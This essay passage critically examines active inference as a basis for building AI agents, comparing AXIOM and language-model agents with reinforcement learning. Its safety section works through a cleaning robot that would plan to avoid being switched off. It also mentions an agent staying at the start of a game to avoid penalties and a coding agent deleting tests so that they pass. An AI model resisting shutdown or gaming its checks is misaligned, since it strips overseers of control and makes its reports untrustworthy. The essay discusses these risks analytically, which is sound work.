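Friston and colleagues also describe Bayesian reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference, and cite the result that a class of ordinary neural networks minimises free energy. This serves their stated aim of connecting different methods, but it weakens the case for replacing those methods, because the principle already covers them. They acknowledge that active inference is "silent" on how particular systems should maximise the evidence for their models. They suggest that some important abilities, such as the brain's ability to navigate, may depend on details of evolutionary history. Those details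 are much of what an engineer needs, but on their account nobody could deduce them from first principles.

De Vries makes a narrower argument from human skill. The organisers of RoboCup, an international robot football competition, want humanoid robots to beat the human world champions by the middle of the century. De Vries thinks a team of toddlers would probably beat the robots that won in 2025. He contrasts these robots with the footballer Kylian Mbappé, who doesn't explicitly use control theory or reinforcement learning. Mbappé's brain and body follow the laws of physics, and through long practice this process produces his skill. De Vries suggests that studying how brains do this may be more fruitful than further improving control and learning algorithms.

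This is reasonable advice about where to look for ideas, but it isn't evidence for a particular objective, because the robots follow the laws of physics too. Mbappé also has flexible muscles, a sense of touch all over his body and many years of practice, any of which might explain much of the gap. To argue from his skill to a design, someone would have to show that his brain minimises free energy in a sense that the robots' computers don't, and that this is why he is good at football.

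A 2026 proposal would copy nature more closely by selecting units that happen to minimise free energy instead of programming them to do so. Whoever selects the units would still need a model against which to measure free energy. If they based that model on each unit's own record, every unit would pass, as the dead bacterium did.

### Teams and ecosystems

De Vries sketches what an active inference football team with no central controller might look like. Each robot has beliefs about the ball, its opponents and its teammates' plans, and scores its own plans by expected free energy. A robot that can't see the ball would therefore tend to move to where it can before choosing what to do. A robot that intends to pass signals this, which changes a neighbour's beliefs and leads it to prepare to receive the ball.

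The robots would calculate their beliefs by reactive message passing. The programmer draws the generative model as a network of small factors, each linking a few variables, and the factors exchange partial results. This can greatly reduce the amount of computation. De Vries gives an example with seven variables, each with ten possible values. Finding the probabilities of one variable takes about a million operations if the program adds up every combination, but only a few hundred if it passes messages.

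Each factor recalculates only when a message reaching it changes. If a camera fails, the rest of the network can keep running, and if a defender arrives, the robot can act on the beliefs it has at that moment. Those beliefs may be poor, but a program that had to finish a fixed calculation first would not have an answer yet.

De Vries adds that the whole team could count as a higher-level agent minimising its own free energy. To qualify, the team would need a collective Markov blanket, collective variables that change more slowly than the individual players, and a collective steady state. He presents the team as a schematic illustration, not a derivation. The steady state seems the hardest condition to meet, since a team losing with five minutes left will usually change how it plays.

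Friston and colleagues envision a much larger network, an "ecosystem" of people and machines that share parts of their generative models. They compare one person exploring a dark room that contains an elephant with six friends who touch different parts of the elephant and tell each other what they feel. The friends can quickly work out what it is, provided they share a language and concepts such as "trunk" and "tail".

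Suppose three people each touch a different part of an object. The odds that it is an elephant start out even, and each touch favours an elephant by 3 to 1. If they pool their evidence, the odds should reach 27 to 1. But if two of them only repeat what the first one said, the odds should stay at 3 to 1. Friston and colleagues want every message between agents to include its source, which would help prevent this double counting. This rule is useful for any network that shares evidence, however its members work.

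Their roadmap is less persuasive. It allows one year for "sophisticated" intelligence (which they equate with artificial general intelligence), two years for systems that can take a user's perspective, and eight for shared intelligence across a network. Even counting from their revised version of January 2024, the two-year period ended in early 2026. In March of that year, de Vries wrote that the engineering case for active inference "remains largely unvalidated". By then, companies were already selling capable agents built on language models.

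### Arguments that engineers can measure

The practical arguments for active inference don't depend on whether free energy minimisation also describes rocks, and engineers can test them one at a time. De Vries makes several claims that benchmark comparisons could support or refute, but he offers no such comparisons.

De Vries argues that a single objective makes a robot more robust, because faults often arise where separate subsystems meet. To test this, two teams could build controllers for the same robot, one from separate subsystems and one as message passing in a single model, and then reduce its battery power, delay its sensor readings and shorten its deadlines. If de Vries is right, the robot should get worse more gradually and need less repair work with the message-passing controller. He says small experiments have shown advantages of this kind, but nobody has yet tested them in large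 real-time systems.

He also argues that agents should represent their uncertainty explicitly. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik have proposed a learning system that monitors itself through general signals such as novelty and prediction error. De Vries objects that a single number for surprise shows that an agent is uncertain, but not what it is uncertain about. A robot that gives the ball a 70% chance of being behind the defender on the left, and 30% behind the one on the right, can look behind the left one first. This seems right, and the accuracy of such probabilities is easy to check. But it is an argument for probabilistic models, and de Vries acknowledges that some reinforcement learning systems use them too.

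He argues that curiosity emerges in large agents made of many smaller ones. Fast fluctuations among the parts average out, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the environment, and the agent can act to reduce it. He and his colleagues get a similar effect in their programs by adding epistemic priors to the model. Exploration in these programs is therefore a feature that engineers add, and AXIOM's scores suggest that they should check whether it helps.

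His weakest claim is that active inference avoids the problem of designing a reward function. Reinforcement learning needs someone to say how good each outcome is, and it is hard to do this in a way that produces the right behaviour everywhere. Active inference uses a preference model instead. But the maze program's preferences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have logarithms of −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, and a reinforcement learner given those logarithms as rewards would rank the outcomes in the same way. The designer has to make the same decision either way, and in AXIOM the preferences are the game's rewards.

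De Vries replies that an agent can learn the parameters of its preference model from experience. But a starving bacterium that learned this way would come to prefer starvation.

### Whether explicit goals make an agent safe

Da Costa and colleagues call active inference a recipe for safe decision-making, because programmers write an agent's goals explicitly into its model. Friston and colleagues expect explicit models to be easier to audit, since people could ask what a system believed and trace how it reached a decision.

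AXIOM provides some evidence for this. Halfway through the games, Heins and colleagues changed the colour of every object. The program often treated the objects as new and played worse until it had relearned how they behaved. The researchers then made it ignore colour and identify objects by shape. This prevented the drop in Explode, where each type of object has its own shape, but not in Hunt, where rewards and obstacles share a shape. Being able to find and correct the relevant part of a model is a clear advantage, but doing so would probably be harder in a model of a busy street, which would need many more clusters.

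But an explicit goal can still be the wrong one. In Cross, the program gains one point for reaching the top of the screen and loses one for hitting a car. The version of AXIOM that stayed at the bottom did well by that goal, although the designers wanted a program that crossed the road.

Curiosity also carries a risk. Under AXIOM's scoring, a program that fully expects to lose a point in a collision would need to gain more than 10 nats of information for the collision to be worthwhile. But it doesn't expect the penalty before its first few collisions, which is also when it has the most to learn from them. Such collisions are harmless in a video game, but a robot that works near people could hurt someone.

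Leventov thinks another architecture may suit engineers who want a say in an agent's preferences. He also raises a more general problem by equating active inference, as a norm for agents, with instrumental convergence. This is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources.

A cleaning robot shows how this could happen. Suppose it has a preference of 0.9 for a clean floor and 0.1 for a dirty one, and none about whether it is switched on. It predicts a 90% chance of a clean floor if it stays on and a 10% chance if someone switches it off. Under its preferences, the average surprisal of the outcome is 0.33 nats if it stays on and 2.08 if it doesn't. If it can plan to avoid the person reaching for the switch, it scores better by doing so, even though its only explicit goal is a clean floor.

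A reinforcement learner with a similar goal would have the same incentive, so this fault isn't unique to active inference. Leventov's equation also seems too strong for particular programs. AXIOM plans only 32 steps ahead and values only points and information, so it has no incentive to protect the computer it runs on.

The concern is greater for machines built on the argument from nature. Friston and colleagues want an intelligent agent to seek observations consistent with "its own continued existence". A bacterium needs to do this, but a cleaning robot designed the same way might resist being switched off, which its owner will usually want to be able to do.

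The claims about safety are also in tension with those about convenience. If people write the goals explicitly, they can inspect them but still face the problem of choosing them. If the agent learns its preferences, people have less to specify but also less control over what those preferences will be. Friston and colleagues accept that technical measures won't be enough to prevent harm, and call for regulation, social policies and ethical norms as well.

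### Whether AXIOM is an agent

AXIOM samples its surroundings and chooses among plans, so it meets both definitions in *Active Inference*. Its code lowers F after every picture, so, as with the maze program, nobody has to interpret it as minimising free energy. It also builds most of the details of its model itself, so its beliefs are less obviously its programmers'. Its preferences still come from the programmers, who decided what would earn a point.

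If the prescriptive reading is right and an agent ought to minimise expected free energy, removing the information term made AXIOM a worse agent. Yet this incurious version earned more points in eight of the ten games, so an engineer who wanted points would have good reason to build it.

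## Language-model agents: built another way, described the same way

AXIOM was still built on active inference after its curiosity was removed, but the best-known agents of 2026 came from engineers who did not start from that theory. These agents run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, and they write software, operate computers and play unfamiliar games. They test the claim that an agent must be designed to minimise expected free energy. They also matter to the descriptive reading, because some defenders of active inference argue that an observer can still describe them as minimising it.

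### How developers make them

Developers usually build language-model agents in three stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If it gives the correct token a probability of 0.25, its loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.386 nats. That loss is the token's surprisal, so pre-training lowers average surprisal directly and doesn't need free energy as a bound.

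The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a problem, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, developers connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Software called a scaffold or harness carries out the model's commands and adds the results to the model's next input.

In announcing *GPT-6 Astra*, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI credited years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). This usual recipe does not include expected free energy. A developer could add a bonus for gaining information, as AXIOM's engineers did, but none of the three stages requires one.

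The formula for ordinary free energy does turn up in one common version of the second stage, in which developers penalise the model for drifting away from its pre-trained version. If the penalty has a weight of 1, training tries to maximise

E[r] − D[ q ‖ p₀ ]

where r is the score, q is the trained model's distribution over answers and p₀ is the pre-trained model's. Suppose p₀ gives three answers equal probability and their scores are 1, 0 and −1. The best q multiplies each starting probability by e^r and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With its sign reversed, the objective is a variational free energy in which p₀ is the prior and r stands in for the log probability of the evidence. But it contains no reward for information, and a developer can arrive at it just by wanting the model to keep writing sensible text.

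### Exploring unfamiliar games

Some advocates make strong claims for active inference. The subtitle of *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) calls it the key to "true AI", and Friston and colleagues wrote that the next generation of systems must have explicit beliefs. In *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (2026), Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues wrote that generative AI lacked a genuine world model and struggled with novel situations.

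ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of these claims because it requires exploration, which proponents consider a strength of active inference. It is a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls and the goal, then plan how to win. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results with two harnesses.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
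|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between moves | Notes that it chooses to write | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories compressed |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Score with reasoning effort set to none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Cost of the best run | $26,098 | $18,817 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with an earlier model's 7.8%, but that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was scored with the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%, which is still a large gain.

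The harness matters because it determines what the model remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar improvement for Sol when it kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. An active inference program also carries its beliefs from one step to the next. The results support the idea that an agent needs a lasting estimate of its situation, but they don't favour any particular objective.

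Astra also explored efficiently. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. When ARC Prize let it write code in a maze game with guards, it built a maze solver, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what it observed. That looks very much like a world model, which its designers had not built in for these games.

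Reinforcement learning could produce information-seeking behaviour without a separate reward for information. A model trained on many tasks where finding things out raises its score should learn to find things out, for the same reason that a maze program that can follow the arrow visits the cue.

### Longer tasks

Outside games, the research organisation METR measures how long a task an agent can complete, based on the time a human expert needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

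In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR also cautions that most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have answers a computer can check. The people who set the times had little background knowledge of each task, so they probably took longer than someone familiar with the project would. Agents also do much worse when people judge their work as a whole.

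METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

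The time scale is uneven. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as those taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply.

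### What the results refute

Language-model agents explore, form and test hypotheses, and complete long tasks, but their developers did not build them to minimise expected free energy. This one counterexample is enough to show that building an agent doesn't require active inference, even if every caveat about the time horizons is correct.

A weaker claim, that active inference would produce better agents, is still open. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions that Astra takes in a game, but not the text and practice problems it learned from beforehand. AXIOM had no such training. ARC-AGI-3 would be a useful test for a program like it, since people outside AXIOM's team designed the games.

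It is also unclear how the energy use of models and people compares. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses in one attempt at a game would cost about 0.067 cents as electricity. At that rate, the cost of Astra's best run would pay for the brain energy of about 28 million attempts. This overstates the brain's advantage, because the price of running a model also covers hardware and profit, but the brain probably still uses less energy.

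The results are also weak evidence about robots. OpenAI reports that Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. De Vries wants a robot footballer that always has a usable belief about where the ball is, and it would have a fraction of a second to act on that belief. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A small language model can also do well on them. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for the benchmark to an open-source one that plays by writing and running Python code.

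### Turning rewards into preferences

Although developers train these agents with rewards, an observer can rewrite the rewards as preferences. The rule is

p(o) ∝ exp( r(o) )

which means raising e to the power of each reward and dividing by the total. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 give a total of 4.086.

| Reward | e^r | Preference | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.718 | 0.665 | 0.408 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.245 | 1.408 |
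| −1 | 0.368 | 0.090 | 2.408 |

Each surprisal equals 1.408 minus the reward, so the plan with the highest average reward has the lowest average surprisal. This part of expected free energy therefore ranks plans just as a reward maximiser would.

Doubling every reward doesn't change what a reward maximiser does. But it changes the rewritten agent's preferences to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and each nat of information then counts half as much relative to reward. Someone therefore has to choose the size of the rewards, which determines how curious the rewritten agent is.

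The full score can also rank plans differently. Suppose one plan gives a certain reward of 1. A second gives rewards of 1, 0 and −1 with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, for an average of 0.575. A reward maximiser takes the first plan. If each state has a fixed outcome, so that there is no ambiguity, expected free energy is just the divergence between predicted and preferred states. This divergence is 0.408 for the first plan and 0 for the second, whose predicted states match the preferences exactly. An agent minimising expected free energy would therefore take the second plan.

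Converting the rewards into preferences therefore does not guarantee that the two kinds of agent behave alike. A general equivalence requires deriving the preferences some other way.

### The equivalence result

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) claim in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* that any reinforcement learner meeting their assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some implicit model of predictions and preferences. They divide the world into external states s, observations o and the agent's actions a, where each letter stands for a whole history.

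They make three assumptions. The first is that the agent and its environment evolve together as a random process. The second is that the possible histories are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This suits a language model, which has a finite vocabulary, at least if the modeller also describes its surroundings in discrete steps. The third is that the agent is "precise", meaning that the external history determines what it observes and does.

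The derivation starts with the negative log probability of a course of action. Leaving out what has already happened, the rules of probability give

−ln P(a) = E[ ln P(o|s,a) + ln P(s|a) − ln P(a|s,o) − ln P(s,o) ]

where E averages over the external states and observations that go with the action. If the agent is precise, the external history fixes both o and a. The probabilities P(o|s,a) and P(a|s,o) are then 1, so their logarithms are 0 and

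−ln P(a) = E[ ln P(s|a) − ln P(s,o) ]

Da Costa and colleagues interpret P(s,o|a) as the agent's predictions and P(s,o) as its preferences. The right-hand side then has the form of expected free energy, and the agent is more likely to take actions with lower values.

To check this, suppose there are four possible external histories with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent goes left in the first two and right in the others. It goes left with probability 0.7, and −ln 0.7 = 0.357. Given that it goes left, the first two histories have probabilities 0.571 and 0.429. Each is 1/0.7 times its original value, so the right-hand side is ln(1/0.7), which is also 0.357.

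The equality holds because the "preferences" are the probabilities of what actually happens. If the agent usually drives off a cliff when it goes left, driving off the cliff counts as something it prefers. The same thing happened when the observer judged the starving bacterium by its own record. Da Costa and colleagues derive the equation, but calling P(s,o) a preference is an interpretation.

Da Costa and colleagues' precise-agent assumption also makes ambiguity zero, because the external history fixes the observations. That leaves only risk to minimise, although they present their result as showing that agents minimise both risk and ambiguity. Describing the surroundings more coarsely can make ambiguity positive, but then the agent may no longer be precise and the equality need not hold.

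### When the model samples its words

A language model that always picks its most probable token gives the same answer to the same input, if the computer's arithmetic is reproducible. But the software often draws tokens at random, so a model might answer a question "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with 0.3. Such a model doesn't respond deterministically to its environment, so it seems to fail the assumption. Whether it fails mathematically depends on what the modeller includes in the external history.

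| What the external history contains | Score for "yes" | −ln P("yes") |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0 | 0.357 |
| The question and the random number used to draw the answer | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| The question and a record of the answer | 0.357 | 0.357 |

In the first row, the external history is the same whichever word the model produces, so both words score 0 even though their probabilities differ. The second row restores the equality by treating the computer's random numbers as part of the outside world. The model then counts as "preferring" worlds in which the random number leads it to produce "yes".

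The third row is harder to avoid. The histories in the proof run into the future, so they include the effects of the agent's actions. If the user's screen shows "yes", the model's answer can be recovered from the external history, which is enough for the proof. A language model that samples its words therefore qualifies whenever its surroundings contain an exact record of them, such as a conversation log.

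But so does a die, if someone writes down every throw. A six has a score of ln 6 = 1.79 nats, and the die's "preferences" are the frequencies of the numbers on the page. Da Costa and colleagues defend their assumption by saying that people are large enough to obey classical mechanics. But in classical mechanics, the state of the whole system, including the agent, determines what happens next. In the proof, the assumption means only that what the agent did can be determined from what is outside it, which excludes too little to identify agents.

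### One description for many designs

Da Costa and colleagues also compare three agents that each get two moves in a maze. One upper arm pays $1,000 for each move spent there and the other costs $1,000. A cue at the bottom shows which arm pays. They say the active inference agent goes to the cue first, while the reward maximiser has no reason to prefer any location and moves at random.

Their reward maximiser is short-sighted. If it planned both moves, it would never stay in the middle on the first, because finding out where the money is guarantees $1,000 on the second. Their formula also doesn't explain why the active inference agent would choose the cue over a risky arm. The log preferences they list change in proportion to the money. Every first move leads to two equally likely external states with an average log preference of zero, and each state fixes what the agent will see, so the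 formula gives all four locations the same score.

Such caution would follow if the preferences counted a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Da Costa and colleagues show that the same adjustment works for rewards. If staying in the middle costs $1 and the loss counts as $1,001, the reward maximiser goes to the cue and then the money, just as they say the active inference agent does. They rightly object that adjusting rewards by hand is impractical in complicated environments, but choosing a preference model by hand has the same difficulty.

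If an observer can rewrite every such agent as an active inference agent, the description can't show how the agent was built. It also gives engineers who use reinforcement learning no reason to switch, since their agents already count as active inference agents. Da Costa and colleagues suggest a more modest use for the description, translating different algorithms into common terms to compare their assumptions. That could be helpful, provided the model used in the translation contains more than the frequencies of the agent's own actions.

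Preferences that an observer infers from an agent's behaviour also need not exist inside the agent. Suppose a coding agent always runs a program's tests before it finishes. An observer could explain this by a preference for working programs, a preference for passing tests, or a habit from training. All three explanations fit until a test is wrong. If the agent then deletes the test, it may still prefer working programs, but that explanation becomes much less plausible if it breaks a working program to pass the test.

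Wilson and colleagues want to fit active inference models to AI systems of any design, much as psychiatrists fit models to patients' behaviour. They require an agent's actions to be intentional, rational and explainable, meaning that an observer can trace them causally to internal states. An observer can look up a maze program's preferences in a table, but a good fit to a language model's behaviour only suggests what to look for. The observer still has to find it in the network, or change something and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

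A defender of active inference could suggest that training has produced a network that minimises expected free energy internally. The information term makes this hypothesis testable. Suppose that after an agent's last move, when it can no longer use the information, an experimenter offers to tell it the result of a fair coin toss. With rewards converted as in the table above, an agent minimising expected free energy would give up to 0.69 of a point to learn the result. An agent that had learned to seek information only when it leads to reward would give up nothing.

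### Passive prediction and the loop of action

Researchers disagreed about whether language models could be active inference agents even before tool use became common. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) treats them as unusual active inference agents. It compares training to perception, because the network builds a model of its input by reducing prediction error. It compares the network's outputs to the active states of a Markov blanket, because they change the world when people publish them, follow their advice or run them as code.

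They thought the main thing missing was a closed loop. Developers trained a new model about once a year, so a model's effects on the world rarely came back to it. They described three ways this might change, each closing the loop more tightly than the one before. A model's published text could enter the training data of the next model, developers could fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously while in use.

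They predicted that closing the loop would make models more agentic and lead them to change the world to fit their predictions. For example, suppose a model gives one spelling a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, but people use them equally often. Its average surprisal is 0.780 nats. If the model learns the true frequencies, this falls to 0.693. If people instead copy the model until they use the first spelling 70% of the time, it falls to 0.611.

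Ordinary pre-training reduces prediction error only by adjusting the network, and it leaves the text as it is. For a network to develop a drive to make text more predictable, training would have to favour networks whose earlier outputs had done so. That could happen over several generations if successive models were similar enough, but feeding models' outputs back into the training data doesn't guarantee it.

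Giovanni Pezzulo, who co-wrote *Active Inference*, and his colleagues saw a deeper difference between generative AI and living things. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise their view, both use generative models but acquire them in fundamentally different ways. On this view, a living thing learns by acting with a purpose and predicting what will happen, which grounds its understanding in its senses and movements and gives it a sense that things matter. Kulveit and colleagues replied that tighter feedback might remove most of the difference.

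Tools have since closed one loop between a language model's actions and its observations. An agent that runs a program and gets an error message sees the result of its action within seconds and can use it to choose the next one. Wilson and colleagues measure this influence as "empowerment", the amount of information that an agent's actions can convey to its later observations. A model whose outputs never affect its inputs has no empowerment. One that can open any of four files has 2 bits over the next step. But a program that opened files at random would have the same 2 bits, so empowerment measures an agent's opportunity to act, not its purpose.

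Kulveit and colleagues had already counted web search and training with rewards as minimal versions of the loop. In most current systems the network's parameters stay fixed during use, so the slower loop from use back to training is still only partly closed. Agents have become more capable as feedback has become faster, as Kulveit and colleagues predicted. But developers deliberately trained these systems to be agents, so the trend doesn't show that feedback alone produces agency.

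Pezzulo and colleagues' view is also weaker than it was. Models trained by reinforcement learning with tools learn from the consequences of their actions, so "passive" no longer describes them well. The point about bodies has held up better. An agent that fails to fix a program isn't injured and doesn't go hungry, and the computer keeps running. If outcomes can matter only to something that maintains itself in the way Nave finds in bacteria, giving a model tools doesn't make them matter to it.

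Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, draw the line there too, although both work at the Active Inference Institute. They call a system "agential" if it produces and maintains itself, which only living things currently do. Language-model agents are merely "agentic", meaning that they give an impression of agency. Gardner and Baulin call this impression a facade over networks that multiply large arrays of numbers, and they also object to saying that active inference programs have beliefs and desires.

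Their distinction is useful, but the argument from arrays of numbers would also imply that people lack goals, since a brain is a network of cells exchanging chemicals. A better test is whether attributing goals to the system helps us predict what it will do in new situations. Gardner and Baulin say that such agents succeed on bounded problems and depend on prompts for their goals. ARC-AGI-3 is bounded, but its players have to discover the goal of each game, although they don't choose whether to play.

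### Whether a language-model agent is an agent

A language-model agent with tools samples its surroundings and chooses among plans, so it meets both definitions of an agent in *Active Inference*. A model that only continues text doesn't meet even the looser definition, because it samples nothing. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) defines an agent more simply, as something distinct from its environment that perceives and acts with purpose. Astra arguably fits that definition too, if purpose includes pursuing a goal that someone else has set.

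The same work requires more of an active inference agent. The agent must represent its beliefs and preferences as probability distributions and use one inference process for both perception and action. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, but these are not probabilities of the hidden causes of its observations. On the descriptive reading, an observer can attribute the missing beliefs and preferences to the model, but the model's success doesn't depend on this.

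On the prescriptive reading, a language-model agent can fail when judged by its developers' scores or its users' instructions. Expected free energy adds another standard only if someone specifies what the agent should prefer. If an observer infers the preferences from the agent's behaviour, as in the equivalence result, then even an agent that ruins its user's files counts as having done what it preferred.
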